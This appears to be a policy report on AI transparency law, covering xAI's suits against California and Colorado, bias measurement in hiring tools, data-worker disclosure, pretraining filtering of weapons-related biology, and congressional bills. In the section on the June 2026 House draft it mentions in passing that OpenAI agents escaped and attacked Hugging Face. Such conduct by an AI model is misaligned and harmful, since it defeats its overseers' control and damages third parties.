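- Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI and other emerging technologies
- the privacy and surveillance groups EPIC and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project
- child-safety groups such as Fairplay and the Heat Initiative
- the National Association of Voice Actors

The AI researcher Stuart Russell and a legal strategist at the Future of Life Institute signed as individuals.

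Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains why groups concerned with severe risk joined. A broad First Amendment ruling could threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as well as AB 2013. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it could close off "a whole avenue of public transparency" that Congress and the states are interested in. Ben Rashkovich, who helped write the joint brief, suspected that xAI might not want any government disclosure requirements for AI. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) notes that the company has also sued Colorado over its AI law.

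The joint brief defends AB 2013 mainly on grounds of consumer choice, public health, child safety and privacy, so the frontier-risk groups that signed it were willing to endorse harm-focused groups' reasons. Their support is good evidence that the two sides share a legal interest, but weaker evidence that frontier-risk groups would fight for training-data disclosure in a legislature, because signing took little effort and helped protect their own laws. EPIC's signature likewise does not show that it would make concessions to save SB 53.

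Free-speech advocates also sided with the state. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes a brief in which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues for relaxed review of laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. The institute says AB 2013 informs users and does not seem to burden xAI's speech unduly. CAIDP filed a brief with AI researchers, and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, joined another.

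Rashkovich and MacKenzie both thought in July that California would probably win. That was before the climate ruling, in which the same court blocked two of the state's other disclosure requirements. Even a win for California could make later laws harder to defend if the court applies intermediate scrutiny, because companies would have a stronger basis to sue and states would need evidence that each disclosure does some good. Rashkovich worries that repeated requests for injunctions would cause such laws to go in and out of effect unpredictably while AI models keep improving.

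## Colorado's AI discrimination law and the disclosures few laws require

xAI has also sued Colorado, over a law meant to stop AI systems from discriminating. That law, SB 24-205, went further toward disclosure of demographic performance than either California statute. Developers would have had to warn their customers and the state about risks of discrimination. Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before anyone had enforced it, and the new law drops most of those warnings. Neither version covers data labor.

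### Whether the law took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 on 17 May 2024, and its main duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026. Legislators later failed to agree on amendments and postponed the law to 30 June, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which covers decisions made from 1 January 2027.

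*Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, an alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the old law as scrapped before it could take effect. The text of the new act is less clear. It repeals the old duties only from 1 January 2027, so read literally, they applied for six months from 30 June.

The state could not enforce them. In April a federal court had ordered the attorney general not to act on violations of the 2024 law or of any replacement passed that session. The order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, so the attorney general cannot later punish companies for what they did during that period. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement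 was still suspended on 8 October.

### What developers had to disclose, and what survived

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance or health care. It defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavors people because of traits such as age, race, sex or limited English. The table compares the law with its replacement. "Customers" are the businesses that use a system, such as employers.

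| Information | Who receives it | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Customers | High-level summaries of the type of data | Categories of data, as far as the developer knows them |
| Limits of the system | Customers | Known or reasonably foreseeable limits, including risks of discrimination | Known limits and risks |
| Testing for discrimination | Customers | A description of how the developer evaluated the system | Nothing specific |
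| Checking the data for bias | Customers | A description of the developer's methods | Nothing |
| Managing the risk of discrimination | Anyone | A summary on the developer's website | Nothing |
| Signs that a system in use has discriminated | The attorney general and customers | A report within 90 days | Nothing |
| An adverse decision | The person affected, from the customer | The main reasons, and the type and source of the data | The system's role and, on request, its name, its developer and the data used |

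Even the 2024 law did not clearly require developers to disclose test results broken down by group. A developer could have described its test for discrimination without giving an employer the error rate for women. But if the developer had found a serious gap between groups, it would probably have had to disclose it as a known risk.

The new law also removes the words "reasonably foreseeable", which gives developers less reason to test. A developer that has never measured its system's results for older applicants may not know of any problem to disclose. Under the 2024 wording, the attorney general could have argued that the developer should have foreseen a problem.

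A separate state law, the Colorado Privacy Act, requires some companies to tell consumers whether they have evaluated a profiling system for accuracy, fairness or bias, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A company can comply without disclosing the results. Job applicants also may not receive the notice, because SB 26-189 had to widen the Privacy Act's definition of "consumer" to include them.

The original bill introduced in the Colorado General Assembly would have gone much further on training data. It would have required developers of general-purpose models to publish a "detailed summary" of their training content and to tell customers where the data came from, how many data points it contained and how they checked it for bias. Much of this wording matches the annexes to the EU AI Act. But the bill exempted trade secrets and all "other confidential or proprietary information", so developers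 might still have withheld a great deal.

Legislators removed that section within a month, probably by 2 May, judging by the section numbers in the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024). The amendment left only "high-level summaries" of the data behind high-risk systems. The available record does not show who asked for the deletion or whether anyone received something in return.

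### Who accepted the narrower law

The 2026 act followed several years of negotiation between groups that wanted more regulation and groups worried about its cost, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the 2024 act, and he later formed a working group to propose them. Senator Robert Rodriguez was the lead Senate sponsor of both acts. The House passed the first 41–22 and the second 57–6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024; *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

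Rejecting the compromise in Colorado would have left a stronger law on the books, whereas supporters of AB 2013 in California had to choose between a weaker bill and no bill. Rodriguez's concession looks larger for that reason, although the court's freeze and the governor's objections had already made the old law unlikely to work as written. Consumers also kept rights to correct their data and ask for human review. The new law limits human review to what is "commercially reasonable" but requires the reviewer to have authority to overturn the decision and not simply defer to the system.

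### xAI's lawsuit and the Justice Department

xAI sued Attorney General Philip Weiser on 9 April 2026. It argued that developing a model is an "expressive act", and that the 2024 law would force it to change its training data and system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) to suit the state's views, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Jenner & Block lists three further arguments: the law regulated companies outside Colorado, was too vague, and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

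The US Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state's AI regulation, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted. It objected on equal protection grounds that companies would have to prevent "disparate impact", which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a group without anyone intending it. It also objected that the law exempted some discrimination designed to advance diversity. The law does exempt systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

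Colorado could argue that the law covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, and so mostly restated duties companies already had, but no account of the case reports the state making that argument. According to Gibson (2026), Weiser instead joined xAI in asking the court in *xAI v. Weiser* to suspend deadlines and enforcement, and the court agreed on 27 April.

The replacement law removed much of what the two challengers had attacked. CFO Dive reports that it does not mention algorithmic discrimination. xAI had until 11 June to file a new request for an injunction, and Mills described the litigation as continuing in October. No ruling on the constitutional claims was reported. xAI could still challenge the remaining notices as compelled speech, under the same First Amendment tests as in its California case. But xAI may find it harder to show that the new law affects it, because the law excludes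 chatbots whose terms of use forbid using them for decisions such as hiring, provided nobody markets or configures them for that purpose.

The old law remained a political target after its repeal. The Trump administration singled it out in a July proposal, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

### Measuring a hiring tool's results for different groups

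To measure demographic performance, a tester runs a system on cases with known correct answers, records each person's group, and calculates each group's errors separately. In a hypothetical example, an employer uses a tool to screen 1,000 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Qualified applicants the tool rejects | 20 | 30 | 50 |
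| Unqualified applicants the tool accepts | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Overall error rate | 5% | 35% | 8% |
| Share of qualified applicants rejected | 4% | 60% | 10% |
| Share of all applicants accepted | 51% | 25% | 48% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 92% accuracy even if the tool turns away 60% of the qualified people in group B. The tool's error rate is 5% for group A and 35% for group B, but group A makes up nine-tenths of the applicants, so the overall error rate is 8% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 35%).

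The usefulness of a disclosure also depends on what it measures. New York City's Local Law 144, one of the few laws that require published figures, makes employers post results from an independent audit of their automated hiring tools. The results compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. In the example, such an audit would show that the tool accepts group B half as often as group A, but not how many of the rejected applicants were qualified.

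Selection rates can also differ when a tool makes no errors. If 60% of one group and 30% of another met a job's requirements, a perfect tool would accept them at those rates, and making the rates equal would require errors. A disclosure law therefore has to specify which figures developers must report, or they will choose the measure that makes them look best.

Someone also has to decide who was "qualified". If that decision relies on past managers' ratings, and those managers underrated group B, the tool could copy their judgments and still score well. Small groups also make the results uncertain. With only 50 qualified people in group B, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. An employer that wanted separate figures for older women in group B might have only a few cases.

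### Why general-purpose models are harder

A hiring tool does one task, so its errors are fairly easy to define. A general-purpose model may summarize a résumé, give medical advice and write a poem, and there is no error rate for poems. When testing for discrimination, the relevant group could be the people using the model or the people it writes about. Developers often do not know their users' sex or race, and collecting that information creates a privacy problem.

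The customer's instructions and data also change the results, so two hiring tools built on the same model could treat older applicants very differently. The model's developer might never see either tool's results.

Developers therefore tend to report substitute measures. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, include results from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. A typical question describes two people of different ages and asks which one is bad with computers, even though the text does not say. A model that picks the older person has relied on a stereotype. The result is useful, but it does not measure how accurately the model screens older people's résumés.

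OpenAI's GPT-5 card also reports scores on the same knowledge test in several languages. These scores are closer to a measure of demographic performance, because they show whether speakers of some languages get less accurate answers than others. Companies have since replaced both models, and newer cards may differ. The transparency index does not track such reporting.

A law could still require something more useful than a single bias score. It could require the developer of a general-purpose model to publish results by group for a few common high-stakes uses, such as ranking job applications, and require the seller of each finished tool to test that tool. Colorado's 2026 law requires neither. It also requires a hiring-tool company to describe training data only "to the extent known", and a company that built its tool on another developer's model may know very little.

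### What advocates want to know about data workers

Requests for data-labor disclosure concern what workers earn, where they work, which contractor employs them, and whether their tasks expose them to disturbing material. The datasheets proposal and the 2025 transparency index both cover pay.

*Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya employed by the contractor Sama had labeled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence to help OpenAI build a safety filter. They took home less than $2 an hour, although OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. If OpenAI had disclosed only what it paid Sama, the figure would have been accurate, but readers would have learned almost nothing about the workers' wages. A useful disclosure would give workers' take-home pay for each contractor and country.

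A worker's location determines which labor laws apply and how much a wage can buy. Exposure to disturbing material can cause lasting psychological harm, so workers need to know about it before deciding whether to take a job. Customers also have an interest in this information, because rushed or badly instructed workers may give poor ratings, which shape how a model behaves.

Data workers have asked for more than disclosure. In 2024, 97 workers in Kenya wrote to President Joe Biden asking the United States to make its technology companies respect labor rights abroad. Publishing low wages does not raise them, but it would help a union compare contractors, especially where confidentiality agreements discourage workers from discussing their jobs.

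No law yet requires AI developers in California, Colorado or the EU to disclose this information, and the available record contains no bill that would. The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 makes large companies publish statements about forced labor in their supply chains, but they do not have to report what contractors pay data labelers.

### Why frontier laws leave out both items

One explanation is that both disclosures belong in laws about how people use AI. This fits demographic performance well, since Colorado put its discrimination duties on systems that make important decisions and the EU put its closest equivalent in the rules for high-risk systems. Legislators have also tried placing duties on developers of general-purpose models. Colorado's first draft and the EU's confidential technical file both require these developers to describe how they look for bias, but neither requires the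 finished model's results by group.

The same explanation does not apply to data labor, because the work takes place before anyone uses the model and the developer or its contractor has the records. A law on frontier developers would be a natural place to require their disclosure.

Potential supporters of data-labor disclosure more likely put other demands first. The California Labor Federation backed both AB 2013 and SB 53, but its recorded argument for AB 2013 concerned the use of AI to hire and evaluate workers, not the workers who label data. The sponsors of SB 53 were concerned mainly with catastrophic risk. No one in these records asked for data-labor disclosure, not even the Federation, which had an obvious interest in the subject, so no one offered to give it up.

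The most direct evidence is for developers' objections, but it comes only from Colorado. Businesses campaigned against SB 24-205, xAI sued, and the legislature then removed the disclosures about discrimination. The reported complaints focused on the duty to prevent discrimination, the paperwork and the vague definitions, so developers might have objected less to a law that only required them to publish error rates by group. The Justice Department's argument would also have been weaker, because such a law would not force a company to change its product.

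Companies prefer not to publish information about data labor, as their low scores in the transparency index show. But there is no sign that they lobbied to keep a requirement to disclose it out of a frontier AI law, and they had no need to, since nobody was proposing one.

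## Filtering weapons-related biology out of training data

Training-data disclosure can also help frontier-risk advocates, because what a developer leaves out of its data may limit the harm its model can do. If a company removes text about dangerous viruses before training, the model may lack the information needed to help someone make a biological weapon. Several research teams have tested this safeguard since 2025. Developers rarely disclose enough for outsiders to tell whether they use it.

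### How the filtering works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest that filtering suits scientific knowledge because a precise fact appears in only a small share of documents, and a model trained without them may never learn it. They expect filtering to work less well against general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, which don't depend on precise facts.

The usual alternative to filtering is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the knowledge in the model. The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't monitor how people use or change the model after release.

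No developer can read all its training text, so software does the screening. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, first searched the documents for about 6,000 terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of them and passed. In the full version of the filter, a classifier (a small AI model that sorts text into categories) then judged the rest. The screening took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

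Developers also have to choose how strict the filter should be. A stricter filter removes more of the hazardous material but also discards more of the useful biology.

### What the experiments found

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document the term search flagged, without using the classifier, which cut 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training.

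The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original set, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version of the test, which didn't let the models compare the choices, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge. The filtered models also resisted retraining on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training.

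Anthropic's result, published the same month, was smaller. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and describe their size only as "medium". The filter covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It lowered the score on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in other subjects. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

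(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

That is still only about three fewer correct answers per hundred questions, from a model that was already weak in the subject.

Chen and colleagues also compared six kinds of classifier. The one that scored best on AI-written sample documents needed too much compute to run on all the data. When they used it to double-check the documents that a less compute-intensive classifier had flagged, the trained model's score on weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect this happened because real training documents differ from the samples. A developer that reports only its classifier's accuracy has therefore not shown that the filter worked.

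Two studies from 2026 looked at how model size affects filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents. After token removal, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document removal had a much weaker effect, matching an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

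Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found a similar trend in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the data and trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters. From the smallest size to the largest, the rank correlation between the models' predictions about mutations in viral proteins and laboratory results rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but only 0.071, or 36% as much, for filtered ones. On other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved by almost exactly the same amount.

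However, Maiwald and colleagues also found that a modest amount of further training could restore the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues likewise say that the resistance they measured is not large in absolute terms, though it far exceeds that of earlier methods. Filtering can delay misuse of an open-weight model, but on this evidence it can't rule misuse out. It also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone gives it.

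These experiments measured knowledge or predictions, often with harmless substitutes, in models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. None tested whether a model could help a person make a weapon. In the protein study, most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, so the average is a poor guide to the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad subjects than for narrow behaviors, and that researchers do not yet fully understand how training data produce particular abilities.

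### Whether outsiders need the data to check

These experiments help test CAIDP's claims that filtering is probably the best safeguard against the misuse of AI for weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has filtered its training data unless the developer describes that data.

The claim that filtering is the best safeguard is stronger for open-weight models than for models a company runs on its own servers, where it can also monitor requests and block dangerous answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and the best later safeguards performed about equally well until someone altered the model, and that using both worked better than either alone.

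CAIDP's second claim is mostly correct. An outsider can ask a model difficult questions about viruses, but a poor score has several possible explanations. The developer may have filtered the data or trained the model not to give answers it could otherwise give, or the model may be weak at science. Researchers who have the weights can investigate further, but users of a closed model see only its answers.

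A regulator concerned with what a model can do today may not need to know the reason for a reassuring result. A good dangerous-capability evaluation measures current capabilities more directly than any description of the training data. The reason matters when the regulator wants to know how long the result will last, for example if the company plans to release the weights or someone steals them, because it is harder to give a model knowledge it never acquired than to recover knowledge it has learned to withhold.

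A truthful statement that a developer filtered its data also doesn't prove that the model lacks hazardous knowledge. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned basic French from scraps of it in English documents. A filter that misses similar scraps of hazardous biology could leave the model with more knowledge than the developer expects. A disclosure about filtering and a test of the model's knowledge are each more convincing when they agree.

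CAIDP's argument supports only a narrow kind of training-data disclosure. A developer could explain what hazardous material it removed without telling an illustrator whether it trained on her drawings.

The argument also seems to have played a small part in the lawsuit over AB 2013. CAIDP planned to include it in its brief, but the passage MLex quotes from the finished brief does not mention weapons data. The coalition brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology does not list weapons among the state interests, perhaps because those interests were drawn partly from the bill's legislative history.

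### What the laws and system cards reveal

Companies' answers to AB 2013's question about data cleaning could reveal this kind of filtering, but so far they have been too general. The question may also miss some precautions, because a developer that never collected virology papers, or bought a dataset that someone else had already filtered, could say that it had removed nothing. The EU's public template has no question about hazardous biology, though the confidential file must describe how the developer selected its data.

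System cards are the natural place for developers to describe their filtering. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they judged the result. Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading developers did at least basic filtering for safety.

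The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes "pretraining data filtering for harmful content", which could easily include weapons. The details cover only duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and the report leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work. A reader who saw only the general phrase might assume that the developer filters out weapons-related material, which the report does not say.

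Developers of specialized biology models have been more specific about what they exclude. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, omits the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, omits a large set of viral proteins. Such exclusions are easier to describe because biological databases already label sequences by organism, while hazardous passages on the web have no such labels.

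### The danger of publishing a list

A detailed list of removed sources would show readers exactly which material an expert team considered hazardous. Even if each paper on it is public, the list could save someone with bad intentions the work of finding and sorting them. EBRC (2026), a consortium of engineering-biology researchers, similarly warns that pooling individually low-risk records in government databases without tiered controls can reveal characteristics of a pathogen that no single collection would, and gives attackers a single target.

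O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out, although they were working with fairly harmless material. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a web page about the project, explains that the team could be relatively open about its data and results because the knowledge it filtered was only a substitute for dangerous knowledge. A company filtering out dangerous knowledge itself would have more reason for caution.

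The danger of publishing a list of removed documents depends on how precise the filter is. According to the page, the team screened more than 400 million documents, so a filter that removed 8.42% of them would produce a list of over 33 million. Most of these would probably be ordinary biology, which would make the list a poor guide to dangerous material. A more precise filter would produce a shorter and more dangerous list, so the developers with the best filters have the strongest case for keeping their lists secret.

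This reasoning applies to the documents a company removed, but it does not justify secrecy about the data it kept. Naming the main websites in that data reveals little about weapons.

### Three ways to check without publishing the list

| Option | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the method but not the list | What the developer tried to remove, how much it removed and how the model's results changed | Readers have to trust the developer |
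| Show the list to a regulator | Whether the removed material matches the developer's description | The regulator needs expert staff, and someone could leak or steal the list |
| Let an outsider inspect the data | Whether hazardous material remains in the training data | The developer must grant access and prove that it trained the model on those data |

Publishing the method is the easiest option, and O'Brien and colleagues show how much a developer can safely include. They reported the filter's stages, the share of documents it removed, the compute it used, and the results from models trained with and without it. A company may not want to pay for a second full-size model for that comparison, but it could use a smaller pair, as Anthropic did. Developers filtering real hazards might need to withhold their search terms.

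Giving the list to a regulator would work better in the EU than in California, because the EU's AI Office can already request confidential information about training data. But a regulator that collected lists from every major developer would create the kind of single target that EBRC warns about.

Outside inspection could avoid the list, because an inspector can search the data that the developer kept. Medical research already has tools for this. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes "trusted research environments" such as OpenSAFELY in England, where approved researchers run programs on health records without copying them, and only results that pass a check may leave. An inspector could run a classifier on a developer's training data in the same way and publish a count of the hazardous documents. Tamper-resistant logs of changes to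 the data, which the paper proposes for pathogen research, could help show that the inspector saw the right dataset.

Nobody appears to have done this at a leading AI company, and few developers give outsiders direct access to their training data. Until more do, the most practical approach is probably for developers to publish their filtering method and test results and give a regulator the right to inspect the rest.

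### Restricting the most dangerous pathogen data

Each developer chooses whether to filter its training data, and a safeguard in one model offers little protection if others can train on the same material. Some researchers therefore want to control the data at the source. Bloomfield and colleagues report that more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data at a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

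Their proposal sorts newly created pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0, the vast majority of biological data, would stay unrestricted. The top level would cover data that could teach a model how variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known strains. Researchers would need approval to use data at the higher levels and would work with it in secure environments. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to companies as well as publicly funded scientists. Researchers could appeal the board's decisions.

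*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026) also favors restricting only a narrow set of data, with regular reviews. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that data can have access controls and still meet the usual standards for scientific sharing. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would apply similar tiers to the finished tools, with checks on who uses them.

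Restricting data could seriously hinder science in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, examines how the levels would have worked early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but officials would have to act very quickly for that exception to help. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that their levels rest on an untested assumption about which data matter most. Some models already predict how well viruses survive and spread from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels are meant to protect.

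Official levels would make disclosure simpler and safer. A developer could state that it had trained on nothing above Level 0, and readers could compare companies without seeing lists of their sources. Access logs would provide some independent evidence by showing which developers had obtained restricted data. Requiring such a statement would also be easier to defend against a compelled-speech challenge than requiring a forecast of catastrophe, because the statement describes the company's past conduct.

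The models that most need such a statement may fall outside the frontier laws. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that the concern is specialized models that learn from DNA, not ordinary versions of ChatGPT or Claude. Such specialized models can be very small. By a standard estimate, training the largest model in Maiwald and colleagues' work took about 6 × 10²¹ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of SB 53's threshold. AB 2013 has no size threshold, so it might cover a public model that generates proteins even though SB 53 does not.

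The proposed controls would not cover pathogen data that are already public. For that material, outsiders would still depend on developers to disclose what they filtered.

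## Bills in Congress that combine, separate or trade the two

Congress has not yet required AI developers to disclose their training data or their models' dangerous capabilities, but several bills would. One would require both disclosures, and others cover only copyrighted training data. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have created federal safety disclosure requirements while blocking California's training-data law, and advocates of both kinds of disclosure responded publicly to that trade.

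### A bill that asks for both

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, a year to write disclosure rules for foundation models. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Mike Lawler introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 26 March 2026. They did so because information about models' training data and testing is "generally not available to the public", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026).

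| Item | What the rules would have to cover | What the bill leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and provenance | A "sufficiently detailed summary" of sources, how the developer collects data, and a broad description of size and composition | Individual works and their owners |
| Demographic performance | The types of demographic information in the training data | The model's results for each group |
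| Data labor | Nothing specific | Pay and conditions |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Results on public or standard benchmarks, and precautions for risky questions, including those about weapons and cybersecurity | Any duty to run or publish more demanding tests |
| Safety framework | Procedures for incidents, and how the developer follows a federal risk framework, a similar standard or a specification of the model's behavior | Danger thresholds and what the developer will do if a model crosses them |

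The same clause on test results also covers hiring, loans, housing and education, so one duty would serve both groups, though neither very well. A job applicant could learn how a model handles questions about employment but not how often it misjudges women. A safety researcher would get scores on public tests but no framework to compare them with, and the test questions may have been in the training data.

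A company is covered if its model has more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or performs well at tasks that pose a significant risk to security, civil rights or public health, among other things. The bill also lets the FTC update a threshold for monthly "output instances" that appears nowhere else in the text. This looks like a leftover from an earlier draft that considered the amount of use but not dangerous ability. "Fully open-source" models are exempt, but the bill does not define the phrase. If the FTC decided that downloadable weights were enough to qualify, DeepSeek could avoid describing its data.

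Unlike SB 53, H.R. 8094 does not list trade secrets among the permitted reasons for redaction. Developers could therefore bring the same kind of claim against it that xAI has brought against AB 2013. The FTC could keep "sensitive" submissions from the public, and companies would probably argue that details of their datasets are sensitive.

When Beyer announced an earlier version in December 2023, he said it would help copyright owners decide whether to take action (Falls Church News-Press, 2023). The 2026 text does not mention copyright, and its announcement adds "capabilities" to what companies must describe. The sponsors seem to have shifted their emphasis from copyright toward risk, although they kept the summary of data sources.

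Capitol Releases lists three endorsers of the 2026 bill: Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also works on severe risk; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; and Mental Health America. The endorsements do not show which part of the bill Americans for Responsible Innovation or SAG-AFTRA would give up.

Developers have asked for a single federal rule to replace several state ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. The article also quotes Beyer describing "lots of conversations" with them. H.R. 8094 would not create a single rule, because it does not override state law.

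### Bills that ask only about copyrighted data

Two bills would help rights holders find out whether a developer used their work.

| Bill | What the developer would disclose | To whom | If it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act (2024) | A summary of the copyrighted works in its training data, and a link to any public dataset | The Register of Copyrights, who would post the notices online | A fine of at least $5,000 |
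| TRAIN Act (2024, reintroduced in 2025) | Records that identify a particular owner's works in the training data | The owner, who would obtain a subpoena from a court clerk | A court would presume that the developer copied the work, unless the developer showed otherwise |

The TRAIN Act comes closest to meeting the needs of an illustrator who wants to know whether a developer used a particular drawing. She would have to believe in good faith that the developer had used her work, but she would not have to sue first. Neither the TRAIN Act nor the 2024 disclosure bill would require disclosures about discrimination, data workers or dangerous capabilities. The 2024 bill expired with that Congress, and the available record does not show that the TRAIN Act has become law.

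Adam Schiff introduced the 2024 bill as a member of the House. Now a senator, he also sponsors the MONITOR Act, one of the strictest frontier-risk bills of 2026. He has therefore asked for both kinds of disclosure, but in separate bills.

### The House draft of June 2026

Preemption became part of a trade after it failed on its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The moratorium had offered the states' defenders almost nothing in return. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, then spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed. According to Bullock, Obernolte accepted substantial federal regulation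 and Trahan accepted broad preemption.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) came out on 4 June as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before formal introduction. It would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue to publish a report on each new model. Much of this wording comes almost directly from SB 53, and the draft uses the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers.

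The draft also went further than SB 53. Every six months, a licensed outside organization would have audited each large developer and judged whether its precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would have licensed the auditors and received their reports. Developers would have had to report any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' escape and attack on Hugging Face. Fines could have reached $1 million per day of violation.

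The audit reports would have been exempt from freedom-of-information requests, though state attorneys general could have opted in to receive them and CAISI would have published summaries of the overall findings. Developers could have redacted trade secrets from what they published.

The required disclosures do not cover training data. The closest provision is a pilot program in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would design a template for documenting models. The template could include a model's training-data cutoff date, but the draft would not have required any developer to fill in the template.

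### Whether AB 2013 would have fallen

The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists AB 2013 among the laws the draft would preempt. It describes SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as "federalized" instead, because similar federal duties would replace them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft makes no such distinction. Legally, all four laws would have been in the same position, but only AB 2013 had no federal replacement.

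A sponsor's explanation does not bind a court, which would start with the text. The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training it. It leaves in place state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment, such as distributing a system or offering it to customers. California could argue that AB 2013 regulates such activities, because a company that never offers its model to Californians does not have to provide a summary, whatever it trained the model on.

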